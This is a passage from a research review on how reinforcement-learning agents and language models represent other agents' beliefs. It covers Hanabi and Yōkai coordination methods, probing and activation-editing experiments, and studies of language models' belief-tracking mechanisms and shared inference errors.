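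| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 50% | Hint |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 100% | Play |

If Bob plays, only the last row remains, and Alice learns that she holds the 2. She could have reached the same conclusion with a nested belief, reasoning that Bob must have been certain to play, and must have seen the 2 to be certain. The public calculation reaches it without representing how certain Bob was.

It also keeps everything Alice needs to work out how certain Bob is. She can take the two rows in which Bob holds a 1 and calculate what he would believe in each. The results form her two-point nested belief. Foerster and colleagues conclude that the public belief makes the recursion of interactive POMDPs unnecessary in this setting.

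Full Hanabi has too many possible deals to list, so BAD stores a separate distribution for each card. In the small game, Alice and Bob would each have a 2/3 probability of holding a 1. Multiplying these distributions gives a probability of 1/9 to an impossible deal in which both hold the only 2. It also ignores how Alice's card affects what Bob can infer about his own, so Bob's belief that he holds a 1 would be 67% whichever card he saw in Alice's hand. Foerster and colleagues reduce such errors by repeatedly recalculating each card's distribution from samples of the others.

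In two-player games, BAD averaged 24.174 points, about nine more than the best earlier learning agents. The best known score for players who cheat by looking at their own cards was 24.9. BAD's beliefs left 40% less uncertainty about the hands than beliefs based only on the content of hints, so much of its information came from interpreting players' choices.

### Imagining one's own hand

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, use beliefs to improve a policy after training. One player looks ahead before each move, while the partner keeps to the original policy, the "blueprint". To look ahead, the player has to guess its own hand. A network learns to predict the hand card by card from the player's history:

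P(hand | history) = Πₖ p(cₖ | history, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

The player samples hands from this distribution and simulates how the game would continue after each possible action. It departs from the blueprint only if another action has an expected score at least 0.05 points higher.

The network computes the searching player's first-order belief about its own cards, which the partner can see. Each sampled hand, combined with the public events, therefore determines everything the partner would have observed, and the simulated partner acts on those observations. In the three-card game, Alice would hold a 1 in half of her samples and a 2 in the other half, and the simulated Bob would be unsure in one case and certain in the other. The samples thus contain the two-point nested belief, although no part of the network outputs it.

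The search achieved 55% of the benefit of an exact method with about a thirty-sixth of the computation, or 91% with a little over a fifth. Its belief estimates are accurate only if the partner follows the blueprint. When both players search, both depart from the blueprint, and Hu and colleagues report that performance falls.

### False beliefs from a mismatched convention

A wrong assumption about the partner's policy does more damage when the two agents trained separately. In an example from *Off-Belief Learning* by Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), a team reveals a card's colour only if the card is playable, so "green" also means "play this".

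Suppose that on the first turn, when only 1s are playable, Alice points out a single green card in Bob's hand. Three of the ten green cards in the deck are 1s. Leaving aside what Bob can see in Alice's hand, the content of the hint makes the card playable with probability 0.3. If Bob assumes the convention, he reasons that Alice would give this hint for every playable green card and for no other:

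P(playable | hint) = 1 × 0.3 / (1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7) = 1

If Alice comes from another training run and would have pointed out any green card, the probability that the card is playable is still 0.3. Bob will be certain that it is playable, and he will be wrong seven times in ten. Unlike Sally, he hasn't missed any events, but his belief is false because he has the wrong model of how Alice chooses her hints.

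Off-belief learning trains agents not to make this inference. An agent learns a new policy π₁ on the assumption that all past actions came from a fixed policy π₀ and that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. The value of an action a is

Q(a | τᵢ) = Σ_τ P(τ | τᵢ, π₀) × V(a, then π₁ | τ)

where τ is a possible full history, hidden cards included, τᵢ is the part that player i has observed, and V is the expected score. If π₀ chooses actions at random, Alice's choice of hint reveals nothing beyond its content, so Bob's belief stays at 0.3. The agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act on their content. An agent trained simply to respond to a random partner would have little reason to inform it.

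This method also calculates the acting player's first-order belief about hidden cards. Researchers can add levels by using π₁ in place of π₀ to train π₂, and so on. Suppose a level-1 Bob in the three-card game plays only when he is certain. If he plays, a level-1 Alice still assigns probability 0.5 to holding the 2, while a level-2 Alice concludes that she holds it. The recursion is in the policies agents use to interpret past actions, and agents do not produce a distribution over their partner's beliefs at any level.

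Hu and colleagues prove that π₀ uniquely determines π₁ for a fixed level of randomness in the policy. Separately trained agents should therefore interpret hints in the same way. However, level-1 agents ignore real conventions as well as imaginary ones. If Alice does follow the "green means playable" rule, a level-1 Bob will keep his estimate at 0.3 when he should be certain. Level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points when playing with copies of themselves, which roughly indicates how well players can score using only the content of hints.

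### A Hanabi agent with two levels of belief

Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, gave an agent explicit estimates of its partners' beliefs. The work dates from a 2019 workshop. Agent i first calculates the probabilities of its own cards from the hints, the discards and the cards it can see. It then imagines holding a hand C, works out what partner j would believe on seeing C, and averages over the possible hands:

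b_ij = Σ_C P(C | hints to i) × b_j(given C)

In the three-card game this gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%, which matches neither of Bob's possible beliefs. Sampling enough hands was slow, so Fuchs and colleagues used only the most probable hand in their experiments. The estimate is then the partner's belief in that one imagined case. In both versions the agent gets a single estimate of what its partner believes, not a distribution over what the partner might believe. Moreno and colleagues' tiger-game player similarly failed when it had only one sample, because it couldn't tell how sure its partner was.

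The agents also earned a bonus for informative hints:

bonus = d(j's cards, b_ij before the hint) − d(j's cards, b_ij after it)

Here d is a distance between the partner's actual cards and the partner's estimated belief about them, so the reward for a hint is larger when it reduces the partner's uncertainty more.

After 100 million steps of training, Fuchs and colleagues' full method scored higher than Rainbow, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a lead of two points in five-player games. Agents with both levels of belief had median scores at least as high as those of agents that only estimated their own hands, and higher with three or four players. But adding the nested estimate without the bonus did not improve on Rainbow. The estimate seems to have helped mainly by helping the agents learn which hints were worth giving. There is little evidence that they used it as an input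 to their decisions.

These results are now historical. They come from agents that had a deliberately small training budget and played only with partners from their own training run.

### Where Hanabi scores now stand

Researchers call a score with partners from the same training run self-play and a score with separately trained partners cross-play. Two-player scores have developed as follows:

| Method | Year | Self-play | Cross-play |
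|---|---|---|---|
| BAD | 2019 | 24.17 | – |
| Other-Play | 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 2021 | 20.92 | – |
| High-entropy training | 2025 | 24.48 | 24.47 |

Other-Play shows each player a differently recoloured version of the game during training, so that players can't give a particular colour an arbitrary meaning. The researchers first tried to make agents reason about partners who reason one level less deeply, but *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that none of these attempts led to high cross-play scores. The researchers did not rule the approach out, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) returned to it.

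The best method in the table has no belief model. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), by Johannes Forkel and colleagues, uses ordinary PPO with an unusually large bonus for keeping action choices random. The bonus discourages agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, and the researchers remove the randomness after training. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues report in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (2026) that the resulting gap between self-play and cross-play is below 0.1%, and they conclude that Hanabi has become less useful for measuring progress.

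The cross-play partners behind these scores differ only in their random seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines robustness to implementation differences. The high-entropy method also does less well in other games. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that the gap between self-play and cross-play never closed in a card-alignment game. In OvercookedV2, where players can't see the whole kitchen, cross-play caught up only after the extra randomness had badly damaged self-play.

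### Tracking moving cards in Yōkai

Yōkai players have to sort face-down cards into groups of the same colour. In the smallest version, two players start with nine cards in a square, three of each colour. On each turn, a player looks privately at two cards, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one that is already face up. Every card must stay connected to the others along a side. Hint cards show one or two colours. A player places a hint card on top of another card to suggest that card's colour, which also locks the card in place. The hint doesn't have to be true.

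Instead of looking at cards, a player can end the game. If each colour forms one connected group, the team wins and scores

S = 5 × (hints still face down) + 2 × (hints turned over but not placed) + correct hints − wrong hints

With four hint cards, a team that uses all of them correctly scores only 4, while an immediate win would score 20. If the cards are not sorted, the team gets a small penalty. Players therefore want to stop as soon as they are confident about the board.

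A player who stops early has had at most three turns and has looked at no more than six of the nine cards. The player can work out the other three by counting colours only if all three have the same colour, which happens by chance in one game in 28. To stop early with confidence, players usually have to learn from their partner's moves and hints.

Suppose Alice has seen that card 1 is blue. Bob looks at cards 1 and 2 and moves one next to the other, so Alice can infer that card 2 is blue too. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also describe a case with a further step, in which Alice looks at two blue cards and puts them together. Bob, who has seen only one of them, later looks at a third card and adds it to the group. Alice can infer that the third card is blue because she thinks Bob understood her earlier move.

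The reasoning in that case involves a nested belief, but the rule "cards that a partner puts together match" gives the same answer. The rule would fail if Bob had misunderstood Alice's move or had moved the card only to keep the layout connected.

Hanabi players can attach what they know to fixed positions in a hand. In Yōkai, the cards move, so players have to keep track of where each card goes, along with its colour if they know it and whether their partner has looked at it. They see which cards their partner looks at, but not the colours. They also see every move, so nobody can miss one the way Sally did. A player can still come to believe something false by misreading a move, trusting an untrue hint or forgetting a colour.

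### Familiar and unfamiliar partners in Yōkai

The first version of *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, by Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling (August 2025), reported that agents played the nine-card game poorly. Their ToMTrack agent had a belief head that learned to predict every card's colour, and a separate input for the last action. It won 48.3% of games, compared with 43.5% for an agent with neither addition. This difference could easily be chance, because there were only three training runs and the standard deviations were about ten points. An agent with perfect memory, which could always see the colours of cards it had already looked at, won 71.8%. None of these agents ever ended a game early and won.

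With separately trained partners, the success rate fell from 72% to about 9% for agents with perfect memory, and from 48% to 3% for ToMTrack. The researchers then tested agents trained with Other-Play, which do better with new partners. They set up a situation in which an agent could complete a blue group in one move if it had inferred a card's colour from its partner's earlier move. They ranked the possible moves by the probability the agents gave them. The move that completed the group came 87th on average for one type of agent and 99th for the other, while moves that put mismatched cards together ranked around 30th.

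The 2026 version supersedes some of these results. With perfect memory and better-tuned training, its agents end most self-play games early and win. The table gives each method's average score and the share of games ended early and won, over 12 training runs per method.

| Training method | Score, self-play | Score, cross-play | Early wins, self-play | Early wins, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
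| Standard | 7.5 | 1.6 | 89% | 18% |
| High entropy | 7.5 | 4.1 | 95% | 50% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 84% | 63% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 53% |

Human players averaged 5.7 points and won early in 65% of games, though the sample was only five people and 25 games. They had to remember the cards themselves. Without perfect memory, the Other-Play agents scored close to zero, even with a transformer-based memory.

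When standard agents stopped a game early, they won 92% of the time in self-play but only 50% in cross-play. With unfamiliar partners, they were often wrong when they treated the board as sorted. One would expect this if they had learned to interpret moves by conventions their new partners didn't share.

Many of those conventions seem to depend on positions on the board. An agent might always use the top left corner to gather cards of the first colour it finds. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues only recoloured the cards during Other-Play training, agents scored 7.6 in self-play and 2.1 in cross-play. When they only rotated each player's view of the board, cross-play rose to 4.8, the same score as with both changes.

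Off-belief learning gives agents less to start from in Yōkai than in Hanabi. At level 1, agents assume that their partner acted randomly. Even a random Hanabi player gives true hints, but a random Yōkai player may put any hint on any card, so neither hints nor moves carry information about colours. Agents can start to learn from them only at level 2, where they assume that their partner was trying to win. Self-play scores rose from 4.0 at level 1 to 4.8 at level 5, but cross-play scores did not improve steadily. Ruhdorfer and colleagues do not explain why.

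### What the Yōkai probes decode

Both versions use linear probes to predict card colours from an agent's internal state. In the 2025 experiments, accuracy rose until the middle of the game and then fell, which the researchers took as a sign that agents lose track of cards over time. In 2026, they trained probes on self-play games and applied them to new games. Accuracy was above chance with familiar partners (self-play) and lower with unfamiliar ones (cross-play).

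Ruhdorfer and colleagues suggest that beliefs become less accessible when agents meet new partners. But a probe fitted on self-play games may also fail because unfamiliar partners arrange the cards differently, which puts the network into states absent from the probe's training data. Fitting a second probe on cross-play games would show whether the information is missing.

Separating the cards an agent had looked at from those it hadn't showed that only agents trained with Other-Play or off-belief learning had linearly decodable information about the colours of unseen cards. The standard and high-entropy agents did not, although they won early in 89% and 95% of self-play games. They may have encoded the colours in a form that a linear probe can't read. They may also have learned to recognise when a familiar partner's moves mean that the board is ready, without working out each card.

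All these probes test first-order beliefs, as Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge, because the labels are the cards' actual colours. To test for nested beliefs, researchers would have to use the partner's beliefs as labels and test the probes on cards that only the agent has seen. They would also need the raw-input baseline, because the agent's input already shows which cards the partner has looked at.

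### Whether strong play needs nested beliefs

When all players know one another's policies, a joint public belief is enough, even in Sally's case. She has no private information, so if everyone knows that she was out of the room and how likely someone was to move the marble, the public belief is the same as hers. A child who saw the move can therefore predict where she will search without keeping a distribution over what she might think.

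Results from the trained agents suggest that strong play needs even less than that. In Hanabi, high-entropy agents cooperate almost perfectly with separately trained partners, although nobody trained them to represent beliefs of any order. They may have learned to do so anyway, but we have no reason to assume this from their scores. In Yōkai, fixed conventions could explain the results with familiar partners equally well.

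Nested beliefs should matter most when an agent doesn't know how its partner interprets actions. Suppose Alice thinks there is an even chance that Bob takes "green" to mean "playable". Before giving the hint, she has to consider that it could leave him either 30% or 100% sure that he can play the card. A public belief can't represent this case, because it assumes that everyone draws the same conclusion from the hint. None of the belief calculations described here represents it either. BAD and Learned Belief Search assume a known policy, off-belief learning assumes that past actions came from a fixed policy, and Fuchs and colleagues' agents consider only what hints literally reveal.

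The successful methods avoid the problem by making separately trained agents more likely to interpret actions the same way. In Yōkai, Other-Play tripled the cross-play score by removing arbitrary conventions, without teaching agents to work out which conventions a new partner follows. Nobody has yet shown that an agent with a proper nested belief would close the remaining gap, and some Hanabi experiments on decision-making indicate that accurate inferences about a partner can harm the team.

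## Whether decoded beliefs drive decisions

A probe can decode information that a network never uses, so researchers also edit the decoded variable and check whether behaviour changes in the way the new value implies.

### Editing a decoded variable

Suppose a probe decodes from an agent's activations h which of three corridors its partner is heading for. A linear probe has a weight vector w for each corridor, and its score for the right-hand corridor rises as h moves in the direction of w_right. Adding enough of that vector to the activations makes the probe answer "right":

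h′ = h + α (‖h‖ / ‖w_right‖) w_right

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so with α = 1 the edit is as large as the activations. If the agent was about to enter the right-hand corridor, it should now hold back to avoid a collision. If it was waiting for its partner to clear the left-hand corridor, it should now set off.

The expected change has to be this specific because a large edit in any direction can disturb a network. Researchers therefore repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. The agent's reaction is evidence that the agent uses the decoded variable only if the reaction is stronger than the one to random vectors and matches the expected change. A common measure, the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities before and after the edit, measures only the strength, so it would also be high if the edit made the agent more likely to walk into its partner.

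Researchers can also use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. If the two runs differ only in where the partner is heading, the copied values carry that difference. Because the network produced these values itself, they are less likely to disrupt it for irrelevant reasons.

### The corridor experiment

Calvin Cao tried the vector method on two cooperating agents and described the result in a 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* The post reports one small experiment and is unreviewed.

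The agents start in a shared zone at the bottom of a 9×7 grid, and three corridors lead to goal zones at the top. If both enter a bottleneck at the same time, they collide and lose reward. Neither agent sees the other's goal, so agent A can learn where agent B is going only by watching it move. The agents share one network, whose recurrent memory keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid, or 2,016 in total. Cao took this design from Bush and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a similar network had learned to plan its moves internally in the single-player box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

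Cao trained linear probes on agent A's memory to predict B's corridor. Their F1 score, averaged over the three corridors, rose from 0.344 at the start of an episode, about chance, to 0.903 by step five. The increase is consistent with A gathering evidence about B. But on such a small grid, B may be close to its corridor after five steps, so the probes could be detecting B's position, which was also a possible explanation for the cooperative navigation results. Cao reports no comparison with a decoder trained on the raw observations.

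Cao then added each corridor's weight vector to A's memory during an episode, scaled to the length of the memory state. A's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but A did not change its course. Only the edit towards the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random vector, and it was 1.35 times as large. This is weak evidence, because if all four vectors were equally arbitrary, at least one of the three corridor vectors would beat the random one three times in four.

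### Why the edits may have failed

The simplest explanation is that agent A doesn't use the information. Cao writes that the agents have to reach separate goals. If their assigned goals never coincide, A can take its own corridor whatever B does, and B's destination matters only for avoiding collisions on the way. Editing A's representation of that destination should then have little effect.

Cao thinks the edits more likely went in the wrong direction. The direction that best predicts a variable may not be the one that affects the policy's output. Suppose the memory holds two numbers, u = p + n and v = n, where p is +1 or −1 depending on the partner's corridor and n is something unrelated, such as the time. The best probe computes u − v, which cancels n and leaves p. An edit along the probe's weights raises u and lowers v by the same amount. If the policy's output depends only on u + v,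 the edit has no effect on the agent's action, although a real change in p would.

The information may also be spread over many of the 2,016 numbers. A probe can decode it from a few of them, and the policy can still use the rest after an edit to those few. Cao considers this likely too, since a choice of corridor is further removed from the network's step-by-step computations than a single move. Or the edit may not have lasted, because agent A continues to see B and its next observation may have corrected the false information.

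Patching could narrow down these explanations. Researchers could find two episodes in which A has the same goal and position, but B is heading for different corridors and A has good reason to act differently. They would copy A's entire memory from one episode into the other. If A still behaved as before, it would not be using what its memory held about B. If its behaviour changed, they could copy fewer and fewer directions to find which ones matter. If only a handful mattered, that would mean the probe had picked the wrong direction, while hundreds would mean that the code is distributed.

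Cao also tried a ready-made Overcooked agent, whose network compresses the whole kitchen into 64 numbers. Adding the probe's vector for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points. This could mean that the agent used the information or only that the edit damaged the agent. Because the 64 numbers are not tied to places in the kitchen, Cao could not tell what the edit had made the agent represent. He names the shared weights as another confound and plans to train separate networks.

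Even a successful edit in the corridor would have changed the learner's representation of its partner's goal, not of its partner's beliefs. The most developed experiments on editing represented beliefs, including false ones, use language models.

### Steering a language model's answers about beliefs

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used the stories about Noor the barista, each followed by a statement about the milk. They trained probes on each of the attention heads, the components that move information between words, in a small language model called Mistral-7B. Probes on many heads could decode whether the statement was true. On most heads, probes did no better than guessing at whether Noor would accept the statement, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate.

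To test whether these activations affect the model's answers, they selected the heads with the best probes and shifted those heads' activations in several directions while the model answered questions about each character's belief. The joint direction in the table comes from a probe for both labels at once and points towards the character believing a false statement.

| Direction | Correct on true beliefs | Correct on false beliefs | Both versions correct |
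|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character accepts it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Joint direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |

In Mistral, the direction for the character's belief had no more effect than a random one, even though it came from heads whose probes worked well. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the stronger signal about reality overpowered it. Another probe direction in the same model doubled accuracy on false beliefs, so Cao's negative result does not prove that his agent ignored its partner.

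But the improvement doesn't show that the edited model tracked beliefs better. The joint direction always shifts answers away from reality, which helps when the character is mistaken and hurts when the character is right. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, about a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. An equal decrease in the odds on true beliefs would lower accuracy there from 95% to about 83%, close to the measured 85%. Mistral may already have distinguished the two versions of each story to some extent but favoured reality too strongly, and the edit may have corrected that bias. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions correct barely changed, from 37% to 38%.

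Zhu and colleagues also asked Mistral what the character would do next. Steering its activations along the joint direction they had found for belief questions raised its accuracy in predicting the actions of characters with false beliefs from 30% to 40%, while a random direction gave 31%. This is modest evidence that the same activations contribute to both answers about beliefs and predictions of behaviour.

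Bortoletto and colleagues tested the robustness of such probes on models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Probes for a character's belief became more accurate with model size and, more importantly, with training to follow instructions. Their accuracy also changed when the researchers added ten random tokens, an irrelevant statement, or helpful information to the prompt, such as what the character believed at the start. A probe's accuracy on one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

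The probes had up to 16,385 parameters, enough to memorise many of their training examples. To test whether memorisation explained the results, the researchers compressed the activations to a few principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and trained new probes with far fewer parameters. The smaller probes kept most of the accuracy, so memorisation was probably not the main explanation.

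Bortoletto and colleagues also steered models without a probe, using contrastive activation addition, which takes the average difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and adds it to the model's activations. In the example with u and v, n averages out, so this difference lies along u alone, and adding it would change u + v and therefore the action. The method improved performance on several theory-of-mind tasks. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and neither explains how a model works out an answer about a belief.

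### How a language model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this computation through Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to answer questions such as what Carla believes the cup contains, and it should say "unknown" if a character couldn't have known.

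For every word, the model keeps a list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. The researchers found that it solves the task by numbering things in order of appearance and looking them up later:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks Bob and the bottle as the first character and object, and Carla and the cup as the second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, it stores these marks together at the word for the drink. "Coffee" now carries the marks of the second character, the second object and the second drink.
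3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the end of the question. It looks back for a drink with matching marks and retrieves only that drink's place in the order, "second".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, it uses "second" to look back again and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. The model carries forward a short reference to the information and retrieves the information itself only when needed.

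Their most convincing test distinguishes the reference to an item from the item itself. They paired a story whose answer was "coffee" with a counterpart that introduced the characters and containers in the opposite order and used new drinks. The counterpart's answer was "tea", its first drink. They then copied the activations at the end of the question from the counterpart into the original. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they did it at layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was the answer to neither story. The lookback account predicts this because the copied reference meant "the first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. Damaging the model or copying over the counterpart's answer would not have produced this result.

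A third lookback handles what characters can see. If the text states that Bob can observe Carla, the model marks that relation at that sentence. Copying the sentence's activations from a story in which the character could see the other's actions changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the correct drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Copying both worked from layer 10 onwards, so the model apparently connects the two places between layers 24 and 31. It may retrieve the observed character's place in the order there, but the stories had only two characters, which was too few to tell.

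In these stories each container has only one filling, so a character is either right about it or ignorant, never mistaken. The researchers report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's false beliefs. The mechanism resembles the record linking an individual, an object and a place in Apperly and Butterfill's minimal theory of mind. A similar record would also help answer ordinary questions about who filled what.

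Steele and colleagues also swapped activations between stories, choosing those that determine whether a model reports Anna's belief about the cup's colour or the real colour. They asked a model for the real colour but inserted activations from a question about a belief in another story. The model gave the colour Anna believed in the original story, not the colour from the other story, so the edit changed whose view it reported without supplying an answer. They found this in three model families.

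They also changed what a character had seen. This flipped the answer in 99% of cases when the model had to infer the character's belief, but almost never when the text stated it.

Their method searches for the few directions that best change the answer when exchanged, which avoids the mismatch between decoding and steering that may have made Cao's edits fail. They acknowledge that enough searching can also find directions that control the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. To guard against this, they kept the directions linear, compared them with random ones and checked that removing them from unedited runs also affected the answers.

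Both studies mostly concern one character's belief about an object. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tests Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on questions about nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the marble is. It classes a question as shortcut-solvable if a simpler question, such as where Ben thinks the marble is, where Anna thinks it is or where it really is, has the same answer. Only the remaining questions require the full nesting. Besides patching, the study blocks the model from attending to one paragraph of the story while it answers. The paragraph counts as critical if this lowers the log-probability of the original answer by more than 1, which cuts its probability to less than 37% of what it was. This can show whether a correct answer depended on the event that determined the nested belief.

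### What text-trained models can show about acting agents

These experiments show that a network without a belief head can still learn internal representations of others' beliefs that control its output. They also show that a failed edit along a probe's weights is poor evidence that a network ignores a variable.

Agents that learn by interaction may still develop nothing similar. Human writing is full of sentences about what people think, and a language model has to predict them. An agent trained for reward has to discover beliefs from their effects on behaviour, and will do so only if that increases its reward. It also has no text to look back at, so it must remember whatever it will need later. Its output also has consequences, whereas Steele and colleagues' models name a colour, and the researchers note that they did not test predictions of actions from beliefs.

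Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying interacting agents in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, only on the actions of two simulated agents. Each agent is a small random machine with hidden states, and each one's output is the other's input. The transformer is an observer, and it needs to estimate both agents' hidden states to predict the next action well.

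An observer that has seen every action can estimate the two agents' hidden states separately if those states started out independent. Separate estimates require fewer numbers. If one agent has R hidden states and the other has S hidden states and X possible actions, a joint belief needs RSX − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs need R + SX − 2. With three states each and two actions, that is 17 compared with 7. Linear probes recovered both beliefs almost perfectly from the trained transformer (R² of at least 0.992).

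The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence of actions and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. They compared the transformer's new prediction with what Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and a perfect one, and mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. Such a nearly complete effect is much stronger evidence that the beliefs drive the transformer's predictions than a shift that merely exceeds a random control. However, Ehrlich and colleagues could not steer the transformer this way for every process they tried.

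A belief about an agent's hidden state is also simpler than a nested belief. The machines have no beliefs about a shared world, so they can't be mistaken about it. In the tiger game, both players' beliefs depend on where the tiger is, so an observer who doesn't know the tiger's location can't treat the two beliefs separately. The transformer also only predicts, and it is unknown whether an agent that acts could be steered as precisely.

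### Reasoning about beliefs without acting on them

Researchers can also have language models act, and compare their behaviour with the reasoning they are supposed to use. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) placed pairs of agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which held a reward. One agent, the guide, knew which box held it. The other had to infer this from the guide's movements, gaze and facial expressions, and the two also talked in three of the ten rounds. At the end, the box nearer to the searching agent opened.

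The guide either helps the searcher or competes with it, and is instructed either to act on its own preferences or to consider and influence what the searcher believes. When they compete, a guide that follows only its own preferences should reveal the reward's location by walking towards it, while one that considers the searcher's beliefs should lead the searcher to the empty box. When they cooperate, the searcher should find the reward under either instruction, so only the competitive games can show whether the instruction changed the outcome.

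Yan and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in 200 trials each. Telling the guide to consider the searcher's beliefs did not reliably produce the expected change. Most models' signals did not point consistently anywhere. The 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL did give clear signals, particularly when cooperating, but the searching agents did not follow them. Some models also tended to choose the same box, which can produce a respectable score even if the model ignores its partner.

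PCM-LLM, a system with a hand-built module for modelling the other agent's beliefs, succeeded in all four conditions. On a scale from −1 to 1, its searchers scored 0.90 for following the guide's signals when the guide followed only its own preferences, and −0.44 when the guide was trying to deceive them. Yan and colleagues conclude that an explicit link between beliefs and actions may be enough for this task. Training two of the vision-language models to imitate PCM-LLM's individual actions did not make the models' signals coherent.

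The study's main measures cover only signals and outcomes, not the accuracy of the inferred beliefs, so they do not establish the title's suggestion that the models had the right beliefs and failed to act on them. Some models could hardly move their agent. The failures could therefore lie in inferring the belief, in planning or in controlling a body. The study covers one scenario and open models of up to 15 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and has no human comparison.

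### How accurate an inference has to be

An agent that acts on its inferences can do worse than one that makes none. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) calculated how accurate the inferences must be to help. Their coordinators infer lasting traits of teammates, such as a worker's rule for picking tasks or a Hanabi player's convention for reading hints. The study therefore covers partners' types and conventions, not their false beliefs. The wrong beliefs it discusses are the observer's.

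They measure benefit on a scale where 0 is the score of a team that ignores these traits and 1 is the score of a team that knows them. Let a be the share of correct inferences, and let ℓ be the effect of acting on a wrong one, relative to a gain of 1 for acting on a correct one. If the effects add up, the benefit is

B = a + (1 − a) ℓ

If ℓ is negative, the benefit is positive only when a exceeds the threshold

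a* = |ℓ| / (1 + |ℓ|)

To gain on average, the coordinator has to be right more than half the time when a wrong action loses as much as a right one gains, and more than 75% of the time when a wrong action loses three times as much.

In one task, a coordinator assigns work to twelve workers who would otherwise choose for themselves. The threshold was 65.5% when a badly wrong assignment only wasted a round, and 77.9% when it also removed the worker for several rounds. By the formula, the loss from a wrong inference was 1.9 times the gain from a right one in the mild case and 3.5 times in the severe one. In Hanabi, the threshold was 62% when the team could survive four wrong plays and about 85% when the first wrong play ended the game. The same inference module can therefore help in one setting and do harm in another.

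Accuracy is also misleading when some errors do much more harm than others. Small classifiers trained to recognise the workers' rules were right only 42–53% of the time, so a rule based on the threshold would reject them in every case. Yet acting on their inferences beat doing nothing in 33 of 35 combinations of classifier and penalty. The penalty applies only when a classifier mistakes a worker for one who does a different type of task, and fewer than 0.4% of the errors were of this kind.

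### Errors that several observers share

The threshold also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose two observers are each wrong about a teammate 20% of the time, and the team loses a card only if both are wrong. With independent errors, this happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If they always make the same errors, it happens in 20%. If one wrong observer is enough to lose the card, independent errors lose it in 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of cases and shared errors in only 20%. So even with each observer's accuracy fixed at 80%, sharing errors hurts the team when one correct observer can save the card and helps it when one wrong observer can lose it.

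Beaumaster and Schrater tested this in four-player Hanabi. Some players read a colour hint as "play the newest card it touches" and a number hint as "keep these cards", and others do the reverse. Teams score 11–13 points when they give only hints that are safe under both conventions, and 18–20 when they know every player's convention. Beaumaster and Schrater gave observers wrong beliefs at a controlled rate, either independently or to all observers of a player at once. Because each coordinator acts on an explicit belief, they could measure the effect of a wrong one directly, which is much harder in a network like Cao's.

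If the team could survive at least one wrong play, shared errors lowered its result by 0.17–0.35 on the benefit scale. With five lives, they raised the accuracy a team needed to gain from its inferences from 62% to 73%, so a team with 68% accuracy would gain if its errors were independent and lose if everyone shared them. The researchers had predicted that sharing errors would help in one-life games, where any mistake can be fatal, but the benefit and the lost redundancy cancelled out.

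Language models share many of their errors. The researchers had several models read the opening rounds of 250 games and infer each player's convention. Three copies of the same model acted as the three observers of each teammate. The table covers only teammates who had received a hint, so that the observers had some evidence to use.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
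|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |

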